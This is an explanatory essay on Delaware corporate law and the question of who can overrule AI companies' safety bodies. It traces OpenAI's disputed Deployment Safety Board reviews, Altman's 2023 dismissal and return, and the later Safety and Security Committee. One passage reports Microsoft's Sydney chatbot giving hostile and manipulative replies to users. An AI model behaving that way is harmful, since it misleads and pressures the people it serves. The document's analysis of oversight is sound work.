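# Executives and Safety Bodies in AI Companies: Who Can Overrule Whom

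## Who holds authority in a company, and how it is delegated

Companies that develop advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, must regularly judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. Several AI companies have given part of that judgment to a safety body, meaning any committee, officer, council, trust or outside board whose job is to judge or check safety decisions. The chief executive runs the business day to day. When the two disagree, corporate law mostly determines who prevails. For OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies, that is the law of Delaware, where they are incorporated.

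Suppose a company has finished training a model, and its safety committee reads the test results and votes against release. The chief executive thinks the committee is too cautious, knows that a competitor is about to launch, and orders the release anyway. Whether her order is lawful depends almost entirely on documents written long before the dispute, which can make such a vote binding in one company and only advisory in another.

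### The board as the common source

Under §141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law (*Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*), the board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it, except where the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate is the founding document that a company files with the state. Delaware judges usually call it "the charter", which can be confused with a committee charter (a committee's written terms of reference) or the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles without the certificate's legal status.

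These provisions do not give a chief executive any powers directly. Section 142 requires a company to have officers who can sign its instruments and stock certificates, and one who records the minutes. The board or the bylaws, which are the company's standing internal rules, determine everything else about officers' titles and duties. Boards usually give a chief executive very broad authority over operations, which clearly includes launching a product. This is still delegated power, meaning authority that its original holder has given to someone else, usually in writing and within limits.

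Under §141(c)(2), a board may set up a committee of one or more directors and give it the board's management powers, either by resolution or through the bylaws. The committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote, other than the election or removal of directors. Within those limits, a majority vote of the committee can carry the board's full authority.

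Only directors can be members of a committee under §141(c). A "safety committee" of researchers, lawyers and product managers who meet before each launch therefore doesn't qualify. Its members are employees, and any authority they have comes from the board, in most companies through the chief executive. Under §122(5), in Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, any delegation to officers or agents remains subject to §141(a).

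Whether the chief executive can overrule the committee in the release dispute depends on who sits on it and who gave it authority. If she set up a committee of employees, its authority comes from her, and she may take the decision back unless the board or the bylaws prevent it. If the board gave a committee of directors the power to decide on releases, the committee's refusal counts as the board's, and a chief executive who orders the release is disobeying the people who appointed her.

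Even then, the full board can meet the next morning and take the committee's power back by majority vote. Directors who do this have some legal protection under §141(e), which covers good-faith reliance on reports from the company's officers, employees or committees. They can therefore rely on the report by the chief executive's staff as well as the committee's.

### From the certificate down to the published policy

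Suppose the certificate of incorporation bars the company from releasing any model above a certain capability without the committee's approval. *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026), an opinion of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, explains why such a clause can work. §102(b)(1) permits provisions in the certificate that limit the directors' powers, as long as they do not conflict with Delaware law. Under §141(a), the certificate can give a power to someone other than the board. The committee's refusal would then bind both the chief executive and the full board, and the committee's members would not need to be directors.

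To change the certificate, the board adopts a resolution declaring the amendment advisable, and then the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. The certificate can require more, such as a supermajority or a separate vote of one class of shares, which is one reason Anthropic's share classes matter. But no company can make its certificate unamendable. Whether a safety clause stays in the certificate therefore depends on who holds the votes, and a founder who holds most of them and has a willing board can delete it.

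If the chief executive ignores the clause, a stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to stop the release. The clause's wording may affect who else can sue. The Delaware Supreme Court treats acts that a certificate specifically prohibits as beyond a company's power. For such acts, §124 allows a stockholder or the state's Attorney General to seek an injunction, and the company to claim its losses from the officer responsible. A flat ban on releasing certain models arguably qualifies, but a clause that only names an approver looks more like an internal limit on officers, which §124 probably does not cover. The provisions on committees give the committee no right to sue unless someone has also delegated to it the power to bring cases in the company's name.

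Speed matters more here than in most corporate litigation, where a court can, for example, annul a share issue years later. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, a court cannot recall them. If the company runs the model only on its own servers, a late order to switch it off can still prevent further harm, though it won't undo harm that users have already done with it.

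Bylaws rank below the certificate. Stockholders can change them, and so can the board if the certificate gives it that power, as certificates commonly do. If the approval rule is in the bylaws, the chief executive still may not ignore the committee, but where the board can change the bylaws, she needs only a majority of the directors to repeal the rule. A bylaw can safely give release decisions to a committee of directors, because §141(c)(2) expressly allows it. But the exception in §141(a) covers only the statute and the certificate, so a bylaw that takes the decision away from the directors altogether and gives it to outside scientists is open to legal challenge.

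An act that breaches a bylaw is often voidable, which means it stands until a court annuls it and the company may be able to cure it. In *Nevins v. Bryan*, a 2005 case that Laster discusses, a company gave two days' notice of a special meeting when its bylaws required ten. The court treated the meeting's decisions as voidable because the company could have made all of them lawfully with proper notice. The release dispute looks similar, since the company has the power to release models and the board could have repealed the rule first. A board that sides with the chief executive therefore has a fair argument that it can ratify her order afterwards. A stockholder who objects has to sue before the board ratifies the order, or challenge the ratification itself.

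A board committee's power usually comes from a board resolution and a committee charter, which the board adopts and amends by majority vote. If the chief executive releases a model that the committee has refused to approve, she exceeds her authority as long as the resolution stands. But the injured party is the company, so the board decides whether to pursue the claim. The directors can also withdraw the model or dismiss her. Stockholders can try to sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, but they must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. If the board does nothing, the committee's refusal has failed in practice, even though nobody with the right to overrule it did so.

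A contract ranks below the certificate, but it can outlast a clause in the certificate because neither side can ordinarily change it without the other's consent. If the company has promised an investor that it will release no model without the committee's approval, the chief executive's order to release one without that approval puts the company in breach. The investor can claim damages or ask a court to enforce the promise. People who are not parties to the contract, including the committee, generally cannot do either unless the contract gives them rights.

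A published policy, such as a safety framework on the company's website, ranks lowest. Whoever issued it can revise it, and they are often the same managers it is meant to restrain. A breach has no automatic consequence in corporate law, whereas courts hold federal agencies to their own regulations. Other laws may penalize a breach, for instance if the company misled investors about its practices or if a statute requires it to follow its own framework. A committee whose role exists only in such a policy is advisory, however firmly the policy is worded.

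### How far a board can bind itself by contract

If managing the company is the board's job, the board may not be able to sign part of that job away. This question has been disputed in Delaware for the past few years, in a case unrelated to AI.

In 2014 Ken Moelis took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public. He held 96.8 percent of the voting power, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). An agreement also required the board to get approval from an entity he controlled before taking eighteen kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, and appointing or removing senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares sued in March 2023.

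Laster ruled for the fund on these approval rights in February 2024. He applied a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), under which an agreement is invalid if it takes away, in a very substantial way, the directors' duty to use their own best judgment on management matters. With the eighteen requirements in place, he wrote, "the Board is not really a board". He held the requirements void, so they were invalid however long the fund had waited to sue.

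Later in 2024 the state legislature added §122(18) to the law. It lets a company agree with current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of named persons or bodies, notwithstanding §141(a). The agreement may not contradict the certificate or include any term that would be unlawful in the certificate. A company that breaks the agreement faces the ordinary remedies for breach of contract. The amendment also applies to older agreements, but according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* it did not apply to pending lawsuits, so the Moelis appeal went ahead under the old law.

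On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling because the fund had sued too late, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. Delay cannot bar a challenge to a void provision, so the justices first had to decide that these provisions were at worst voidable. They reached that conclusion because the company could lawfully have put the same rights into its certificate. They did not decide whether the consent rights were valid as written, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that they did not address the substance of the new statute either. A company that wants to give someone a contractual veto over releases would do better to rely on §122(18) than on the Moelis appeal.

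Laster has since drawn much broader lessons from the reversal. On his reading, a certificate can restrict even decisions that lawyers once regarded as the core of a board's job, in as much detail as its drafters like. It can also reshape the directors' fiduciary duties, which are the duties of care and loyalty they owe to the company and its stockholders. The fund had argued that anyone who takes over a board power through the certificate must also take on the directors' duties. The justices did not adopt that argument, and if they meant to reject it, a safety body could hold a veto in the certificate without owing the stockholders any fiduciary duties. However, Laster is inferring this from what the justices left out, and he is the judge they had just reversed.

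Section 122(18) can help a safety body only indirectly, because the company's counterparty must be a current or prospective stockholder. A committee of scientists who own no shares does not qualify, but the company could promise a stockholder, such as a charitable foundation, that it will release nothing without the scientists' consent. The foundation would then hold the right to sue. Any contractual approval right, including OpenAI's, depends on its holder's willingness to enforce it against a company in which the holder may own a large stake.

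Drafters can also weaken such a right with an escape clause. The founders and other early owners of Goosehead, an insurance business, had consent rights much like those of Moelis. Under a settlement that Laster approved in June 2026, the board may act without their consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require this, normally after giving them notice and a hearing. If a safety agreement had the same clause, a chief executive who wanted to release a model despite a veto would need to persuade the directors that their duties required the release. The holder of the veto could dispute that in court, but the model might already have been released by then.

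### What directors and officers owe

The documents specify who may decide, but not whether a board with final authority must give any weight to safety.

OpenAI's main operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies that name a public benefit in their certificates of incorporation. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires PBC directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and that public benefit. This duty gives the committee only a weak argument, because under §365(b) a director satisfies it if the decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested. Directors owe no duty to members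 of the public on account of the public benefit, so people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot sue under this provision.

Stockholders can sue a PBC over how it balances competing interests, but §367 requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2 percent of the shares between them. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, that is $10 billion of stock. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a PBC becomes far easier to sue over its balancing once it goes public.

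Before July 2026, there was almost no case law on what directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe stockholders in a sale of control, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). On 29 July, the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the facts. MPower Financing, a PBC, was running out of cash, and a special committee of independent directors approved a rescue that would raise two lenders' combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 precedent, directors of an ordinary company would have had to seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that PBC directors have no such duty. It dismissed the case because the plaintiffs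 accepted that the committee was disinterested and challenged only its search for better financial terms, not its balancing of the other interests. The court left open whether a stricter form of review might apply to PBC boards in other sales of control.

A model release involves no sale of control, but the same statutory protection covers any decision that calls for balancing. Directors are well protected whether they back the safety committee and give up a quarter's revenue or hear the committee out and then back the chief executive. Their decision must be informed, which gives the committee a little leverage, because directors who never saw its reasons will struggle to claim that they balanced anything. The protection covers only directors, so a chief executive who orders the release as an officer cannot invoke it.

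Directors of every Delaware company also owe a duty of oversight, which dates to the 1996 *Caremark* decision about a health-care company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach this duty if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information they receive. A plaintiff must show bad faith, and even gross negligence is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory to win on in corporate law.

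Two later cases made it somewhat easier to enforce where safety is central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed because the board apparently had no committee, regular process or protocol for hearing about food safety. In the *Boeing* case of 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed based on allegations that no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety. The defendants settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing itself. Neither court held a trial on whether the directors were liable.

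The *McDonald's* decision of January 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers, who must watch for problems within their own area and report serious ones upwards. This duty bears directly on a chief executive who keeps the committee's vote from the board, but much less on one who reports the vote and persuades the board to reject it. Delaware judges have mostly applied the duty to lawbreaking and have been reluctant to apply it to business risks that turned out badly, as in the *Citigroup* case of 2009 over losses on subprime mortgages. If the release breaks no law and the directors knew what they were approving, an oversight claim will probably fail.

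### Four ways to defeat a safety body

In the dispute described so far, the chief executive issues an override, which is an order by an executive or superior that sets aside a decision the safety body has made. An override is lawful if the body only advises, or if the person giving the order kept the final say. It leaves a dated record of both the safety body's refusal and the order that contradicted it.

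A chief executive can also act less openly than by overruling the safety body. One way is to bypass it, so that the company acts without its decision. For example, she might declare that a model is a minor update of an earlier one and needs no review. Whether this breaks the rules depends on who has the authority to classify models. If she has it, the safety body may never get a chance to object.

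Revocation means that the board withdraws the committee's power over releases or rewrites it, perhaps by changing "approve" to "review". Replacement leaves the power intact but changes who holds it. A board can usually change its committees' members at any time, but normally only the stockholders can remove a director from the board. Under §141(k), they can do so by majority vote and without cause, unless the directors serve staggered terms or another exception applies. Where one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove that director without cause. If a safety committee opposes an executive who controls enough votes, she can therefore replace its members by the next meeting.

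### Six questions for every case

The same six questions apply to each case in the following sections. The answers here are for a committee of directors whose power over releases comes from an ordinary board resolution.

1. Which instrument grants the power? The resolution, together with any committee charter that the board adopted under it.
2. Is it a power to decide, to delay or only to advise? To decide, if the board delegated its own authority over releases. A right to hold a model back until the full board has met would be a power to delay, and a duty to "make recommendations" is advice.
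3. Who judges what falls within the power? If the resolution is silent, in practice the chief executive, since her staff choose what to send to the committee.
4. Who can reverse a decision? The full board, by majority vote.
5. Who can remove the members or rewrite the grant? The board can do both as far as the committee is concerned, while the members' seats as directors depend on the stockholders.
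6. Who can enforce the power? The board, and stockholders who manage to bring a derivative suit.

If the certificate of incorporation granted the same power, the board could not reverse the committee on its own, and changing the grant would require a stockholder vote. The chief executive might still decide which models the committee can see.

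## OpenAI, 2022–2023: disputed release reviews and the failed removal of the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Two bodies could then check its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a release. OpenAI ran the Deployment Safety Board jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor, and the nonprofit's board of directors controlled the whole company. The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within five days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

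Three disputes over safety reviews preceded Altman's dismissal. Much of the evidence about them comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Witnesses testified under oath in the spring of 2026, several by recorded deposition, but many of Altman's critics among them had fallen out with him or lost their board seats when he returned. The jury rejected Musk's suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's shift towards profit, so the verdict did not settle who had told the truth about the reviews.

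### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft described this body in a statement of its AI safety policies in October 2023, shortly before a British government summit on the subject. The two companies had set up its procedures in 2021. A model that crossed a capability threshold they had agreed on was due for review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff gave the reviewers files explaining how the model's risks had been found, measured and reduced, including the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the process.

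Neither company appears to have published the safety board's membership, the number of seats each side held or the voting rule. The reviewers also had few settled methods, so an approval in 2022 depended on colleagues' judgment, without an agreed test. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then a director of the nonprofit, testified that making AI models is closer to alchemy than to chemistry. She said the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial live for *The Verge*.

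Most of the six questions have no public answer for this body. Its authority may have come from the partnership contract, which each company could have enforced against the other, or only from working practice, which either could have abandoned. Witnesses and reporters speak of its "approval", which suggests it had the power to decide. But no published document shows what would have happened if it had refused, or whether Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could have agreed to ignore a refusal. It is also unclear whether the nonprofit's directors had any right to see its decisions, although in the first dispute one director learned what it had decided by asking.

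### Three features of GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, as the directors discussed three additions to GPT-4, Altman told them that the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Keach Hagey (2025) reported this in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, and *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it among the article's main facts. Toner had made a more general complaint in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well they worked.

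Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who served on the board with Toner, gave a similar account under oath. She testified, Courthouse News reported, that Altman had claimed the safety board had tested and reviewed three variants of ChatGPT, when only one had been through that process. The two accounts differ on what the three things were and on whether the claim concerned review or approval. The second difference could matter to Altman's defence, because a product can be awaiting a decision without having been approved. Both directors gave the same count, but both later voted to remove him. The safety board's dated records would show which of the three it had received and which it had approved.

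Altman does not seem to have answered this charge specifically. At the trial he responded to the attacks on his honesty in general terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two OpenAI directors who joined after the removal, had already rejected Toner's and McCauley's claims in *The Economist* in May 2024, relying on an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale.

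This was not an override, because nobody had refused anything. It would be a bypass if OpenAI had released the two unapproved features anyway, but neither account includes such a release. That leaves an incorrect report to the directors. Altman may have known it was wrong, or he may have heard that reviews were under way and assumed they were finished. The incident alone cannot show which. A less curious director could have relied on his report in good faith without breaching any duty.

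### Microsoft's test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on preparing for far more capable systems, described the episode in court. Hagey reported that the nonprofit's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, had mentioned the test during the meeting.

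In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told the *New York Times* that the tests in India had not used OpenAI's models. After the newspaper published its article, he acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

This is the clearest bypass of the three. The model was subject to the companies' review process, but Microsoft gave users access to it before the reviewers had decided. thezvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, but the public accounts do not establish that he knew of it beforehand. The directors objected that he didn't tell them afterwards. They had no authority over Microsoft's managers, and if Altman didn't tell them about the test, they could not even ask OpenAI to complain to Microsoft.

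It is hard to say how much harm the test did. In early 2023, soon after Microsoft launched its chatbot more widely, the chatbot became notorious, under its internal name Sydney, for hostile and manipulative replies. thezvi argues that records of this behaviour entered the training data of later models and may have affected them permanently. This is possible, but he does not measure the effect. The more immediate problem was that Microsoft ran the first known public test of GPT-4 without the review that the two companies had designed for such a model.

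### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents. Altman had told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought this model did not need a review by the Deployment Safety Board. According to Hagey, the company's top lawyer denied saying this. When lawyers asked Murati in a video deposition whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. McCauley also testified that Altman had misreported the lawyers' position.

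The evidence is better than in the dispute over the three features, because Altman had spoken to Murati herself and she repeated the charge under oath. There could still have been a misunderstanding, since somebody else in the legal department might have made a loose remark that Altman treated as a ruling. Murati could testify only to what he told her and why she disbelieved it. Altman seems to have given no detailed public reply on this point either.

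Murati's reported answer concerned only Altman's claim about the lawyers, not whether GPT-4 Turbo was then released without a review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that it was. He presented this to an expert witness as a fact he expected to prove, and Piedmont Exedra reported that the witness gave his opinion on that assumption without judging whether it was true. thezvi also writes as if the model skipped review. He thinks that choice was "not crazy" but calls lying about the lawyers' opinion unacceptable.

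If she is right, Altman tried to bypass the safety body, and if Molo is also right, he did bypass it. Either way, his method was to say that the model was outside the body's remit. This required no confrontation with the reviewers, and it could have worked if Murati had taken his word. GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of a model the reviewers had already seen, so an honest lawyer might well have given the advice Altman described, which makes the alleged falsehood harder to explain.

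### What the nonprofit's directors could do

On the public evidence, the Deployment Safety Board had not refused a release in any of these disputes, so Altman had no refusal to overrule. The directors had much stronger legal powers than the safety board, but they could not trust what they heard about its work.

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was a Delaware corporation without stockholders. It controlled the for-profit business in which outsiders had invested through a management company. Its directors appointed the chief executive, and a majority of them could elect and remove directors. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, but it had no vote. Unlike ordinary stockholders, OpenAI's investors could not vote out the directors. An outsider who wanted to undo the board's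 decision would have had to sue or persuade a state attorney general, who supervises charities, to act.

David Schizer, the expert whom Molo questioned, testified that choosing and evaluating a chief executive are among a nonprofit board's most important duties. He said a board may dismiss a chief executive if it finds that he is not advancing the mission. The board did not first have to prove a breach of contract or a dangerous product.

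Altman could have prevented the vote to remove him by filling the board's empty seats. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three left during the year without being replaced. thezvi counts those three as Altman's allies and considers his failure to replace them a serious blunder. Six directors remained: Altman, Brockman, Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who did not work for the company, needed one more vote for a majority, and only Sutskever was likely to provide it.

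Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, Bloomberg Government reported from his testimony. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalls discussing them with the three independent directors, after which D'Angelo or all three asked him to collect supporting screenshots, many of which came from Murati. One complaint involved the board. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave because of an article Toner had written, but McCauley had said no such thing. If the story had worked, Altman would have forced out a director who kept checking his claims.

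### The five days

On Friday 17 November, four of Altman's fellow directors dismissed him as chief executive and told him over a video call. They also removed him from the board and Brockman as its chair. They had hoped Brockman would stay on as president, but he resigned that day. In a public statement quoted in Neuron Makers' *The Blip*, OpenAI said Altman was dismissed because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors' work. The statement gave no examples. The directors made Murati interim chief executive. According to thezvi, they did not tell even her why they had acted, although much of their evidence came from her, and they kept quiet partly to protect her as a source.

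Employees and investors spent Saturday demanding an explanation. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that Altman's removal was caused by a breakdown in communication, not by malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and later testified that she had feared OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). During the crisis, Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied that they were very bad. The exchange came out as evidence in 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

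Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday. Murati wanted him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. He also said publicly that he was willing to hire OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them.

On Monday, employees signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed by morning, and more than 700 had signed by the end of the day. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

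The two sides announced an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. The agreement also provided for an independent investigation. At the end of the month OpenAI confirmed the new board and gave Microsoft a non-voting seat, as Laird (2023) reported in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*.

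The directors reversed their own decision and gave up their seats in a negotiated deal, so legally nobody had overruled the board. The employees and Microsoft had no right to remove a director, but they had made staying on the board seem worse than leaving.

### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but did not release the underlying findings.

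WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. The directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. On the legal question, WilmerHale found that the directors had "acted within [their] broad discretion", although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

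The finding on discretion is the firmest of these, because it fits the nonprofit's structure and went against the interests of the executives who had returned. The account of the causes is much less detailed. Fortune (2024) pointed out that OpenAI did not explain what caused the loss of trust or how it led to a dismissal. Readers therefore cannot tell whether WilmerHale examined the three review disputes, or whom it believed. WilmerHale's client was also a board created by the settlement with Altman. On the day the board published the summary, it endorsed his leadership, restored his seat and elected three new directors.

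The words about product safety do not settle the disputes either. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch report, lists the Indian test among the red flags that led to the firing. That can be true even if no director thought GPT-4 was dangerous. Toner testified that she was used to the board not being informed, as the Daily Journal reported, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Taylor and Summers replied in their *Economist* article that ChatGPT was a research project running on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer about the danger of the launch, but it does not explain why Altman did not tell the directors about it.

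Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that Toner said in a podcast interview that a board could not work if it distrusted the chief executive who was its main source of information. The directors had no safety staff of their own. If Altman misinformed them about reviews, they could not judge whether a release was safe, and WilmerHale could accurately classify the result as a loss of trust. thezvi thinks Altman deserved to go, but attributes the firing to ordinary misconduct by a chief executive rather than worries about AI risk.

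### Was the power empty or badly used?

On one reading, the directors had little practical power from the start, despite their legal authority. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers, who could resign, and in models that ran on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, and Nadella claimed in an interview that month that his company had the people, computing power and rights to continue by itself. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, which meant that many of the people who signed the letter stood to lose a great deal of money if OpenAI collapsed. thezvi concludes that Altman's old assurance that the board could fire him means very little in practice.

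But signing the letter was easier than changing employers, and no large group of staff had moved by Tuesday. Microsoft would have had to find pay, equipment and work for hundreds of researchers at short notice. The directors also had enough power to win concessions in the negotiations. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman stayed off the board for almost four months and accepted an investigation of his own conduct.

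The alternative explanation is that the directors had a usable power and wasted it. They gave the public one vague sentence, found no lasting successor and didn't win over Murati, whose cooperation they were counting on. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?* raises doubts about the legal advice they received, and even about whether they sought any. If they had appeared with Murati on the first afternoon and explained the GPT-4 Turbo episode and the false story about McCauley, some employees might at least have waited before signing.

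Toner said on the podcast, however, that the directors acted in secret because they feared Altman would do everything he could to undermine them as soon as he suspected a vote. If they were right, their poor preparation was partly a result of their weakness, because consulting staff, investors or Microsoft would have given Altman time to organise. Without that consultation, they had no allies when the news broke. This complicates the second reading, because advice to prepare better assumes that a board can prepare in private.

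The employees' fear also reinforced itself. A researcher who trusted the board might still sign if she expected her colleagues to leave, because she would have little reason to stay without them. Campbell, who took safety seriously enough to testify about the Indian test, said she had understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI falling apart. Murati feared that researchers would defect to Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI. Antena 3 reported that she made rallying them around Microsoft and Salesforce a key part of her plan to hold the company together. A fuller explanation would have had the best chance of working on Friday, before those expectations formed, while even a good one might have changed few minds by Monday.

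Legally, the directors could probably have held out longer against Altman's return, even at the risk of destroying OpenAI. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that executives told them the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied, in substance, that it could be consistent. A charity created to develop AI for the benefit of humanity does not have to survive in all circumstances. But it is doubtful that holding out would have served the mission if the same researchers had continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say over them.

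Some of the evidence that would help decide between the two readings probably exists. Messages that employees sent each other before they signed would show whether they wanted reasons, wanted Altman whatever the reasons were, or mainly feared being left behind. If many wrote that they would have stayed had the board shown them proof, the board failed because it did not explain itself. The contracts with Microsoft and the terms of the share sale also matter. If Microsoft could have cut off computing power or kept using the newest models after a change of chief executive, or if the buyers could have withdrawn once Altman left, the board was weak regardless of what it said. Detailed job offers from Microsoft, with salaries and start dates, would suggest that the threat to leave was real. Their absence would suggest that the directors gave in to a threat they could have tested.

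OpenAI's first formal change was to state the board's authority over releases more clearly. In December 2023 it published guidelines that allowed the directors to hold back a model that management considered safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). The old board's legal authority had not been in doubt in November, and the guidelines gave the new board no control over the staff or the computing power.

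## OpenAI since 2024: a safety committee that can halt releases

The directors who took over after Altman's return in November 2023 could hold back a model, but none had the specific job of examining models. On 28 May 2024, shortly after OpenAI had begun training its next major system, they created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to do that job and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Altman himself. Five employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of security.

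This committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Delaware law would not have allowed it much more power, because some of its members were not directors. Six of its nine original members were Altman and five people who worked under him. They could bring expertise to the board, but they were in no position to check the chief executive.

The SSC's own review led OpenAI to make it an independent committee of directors, a change OpenAI announced on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee.

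Company leaders would now brief the SSC on the safety tests for major releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The announcement does not make clear whether the committee could order a delay if the rest of the board disagreed. The directors adopted a written consent on 15 September that may settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

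### What California and Delaware required

At that time the OpenAI nonprofit still controlled the for-profit business, so a committee of its board could use the board's authority throughout the company. OpenAI's first plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), from December 2024, would have had the nonprofit give up control and concentrate on charitable work in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 they let a revised version go ahead in exchange for about twenty commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the PBC's directors and received 26 percent of the PBC's shares, then worth about $130 billion.

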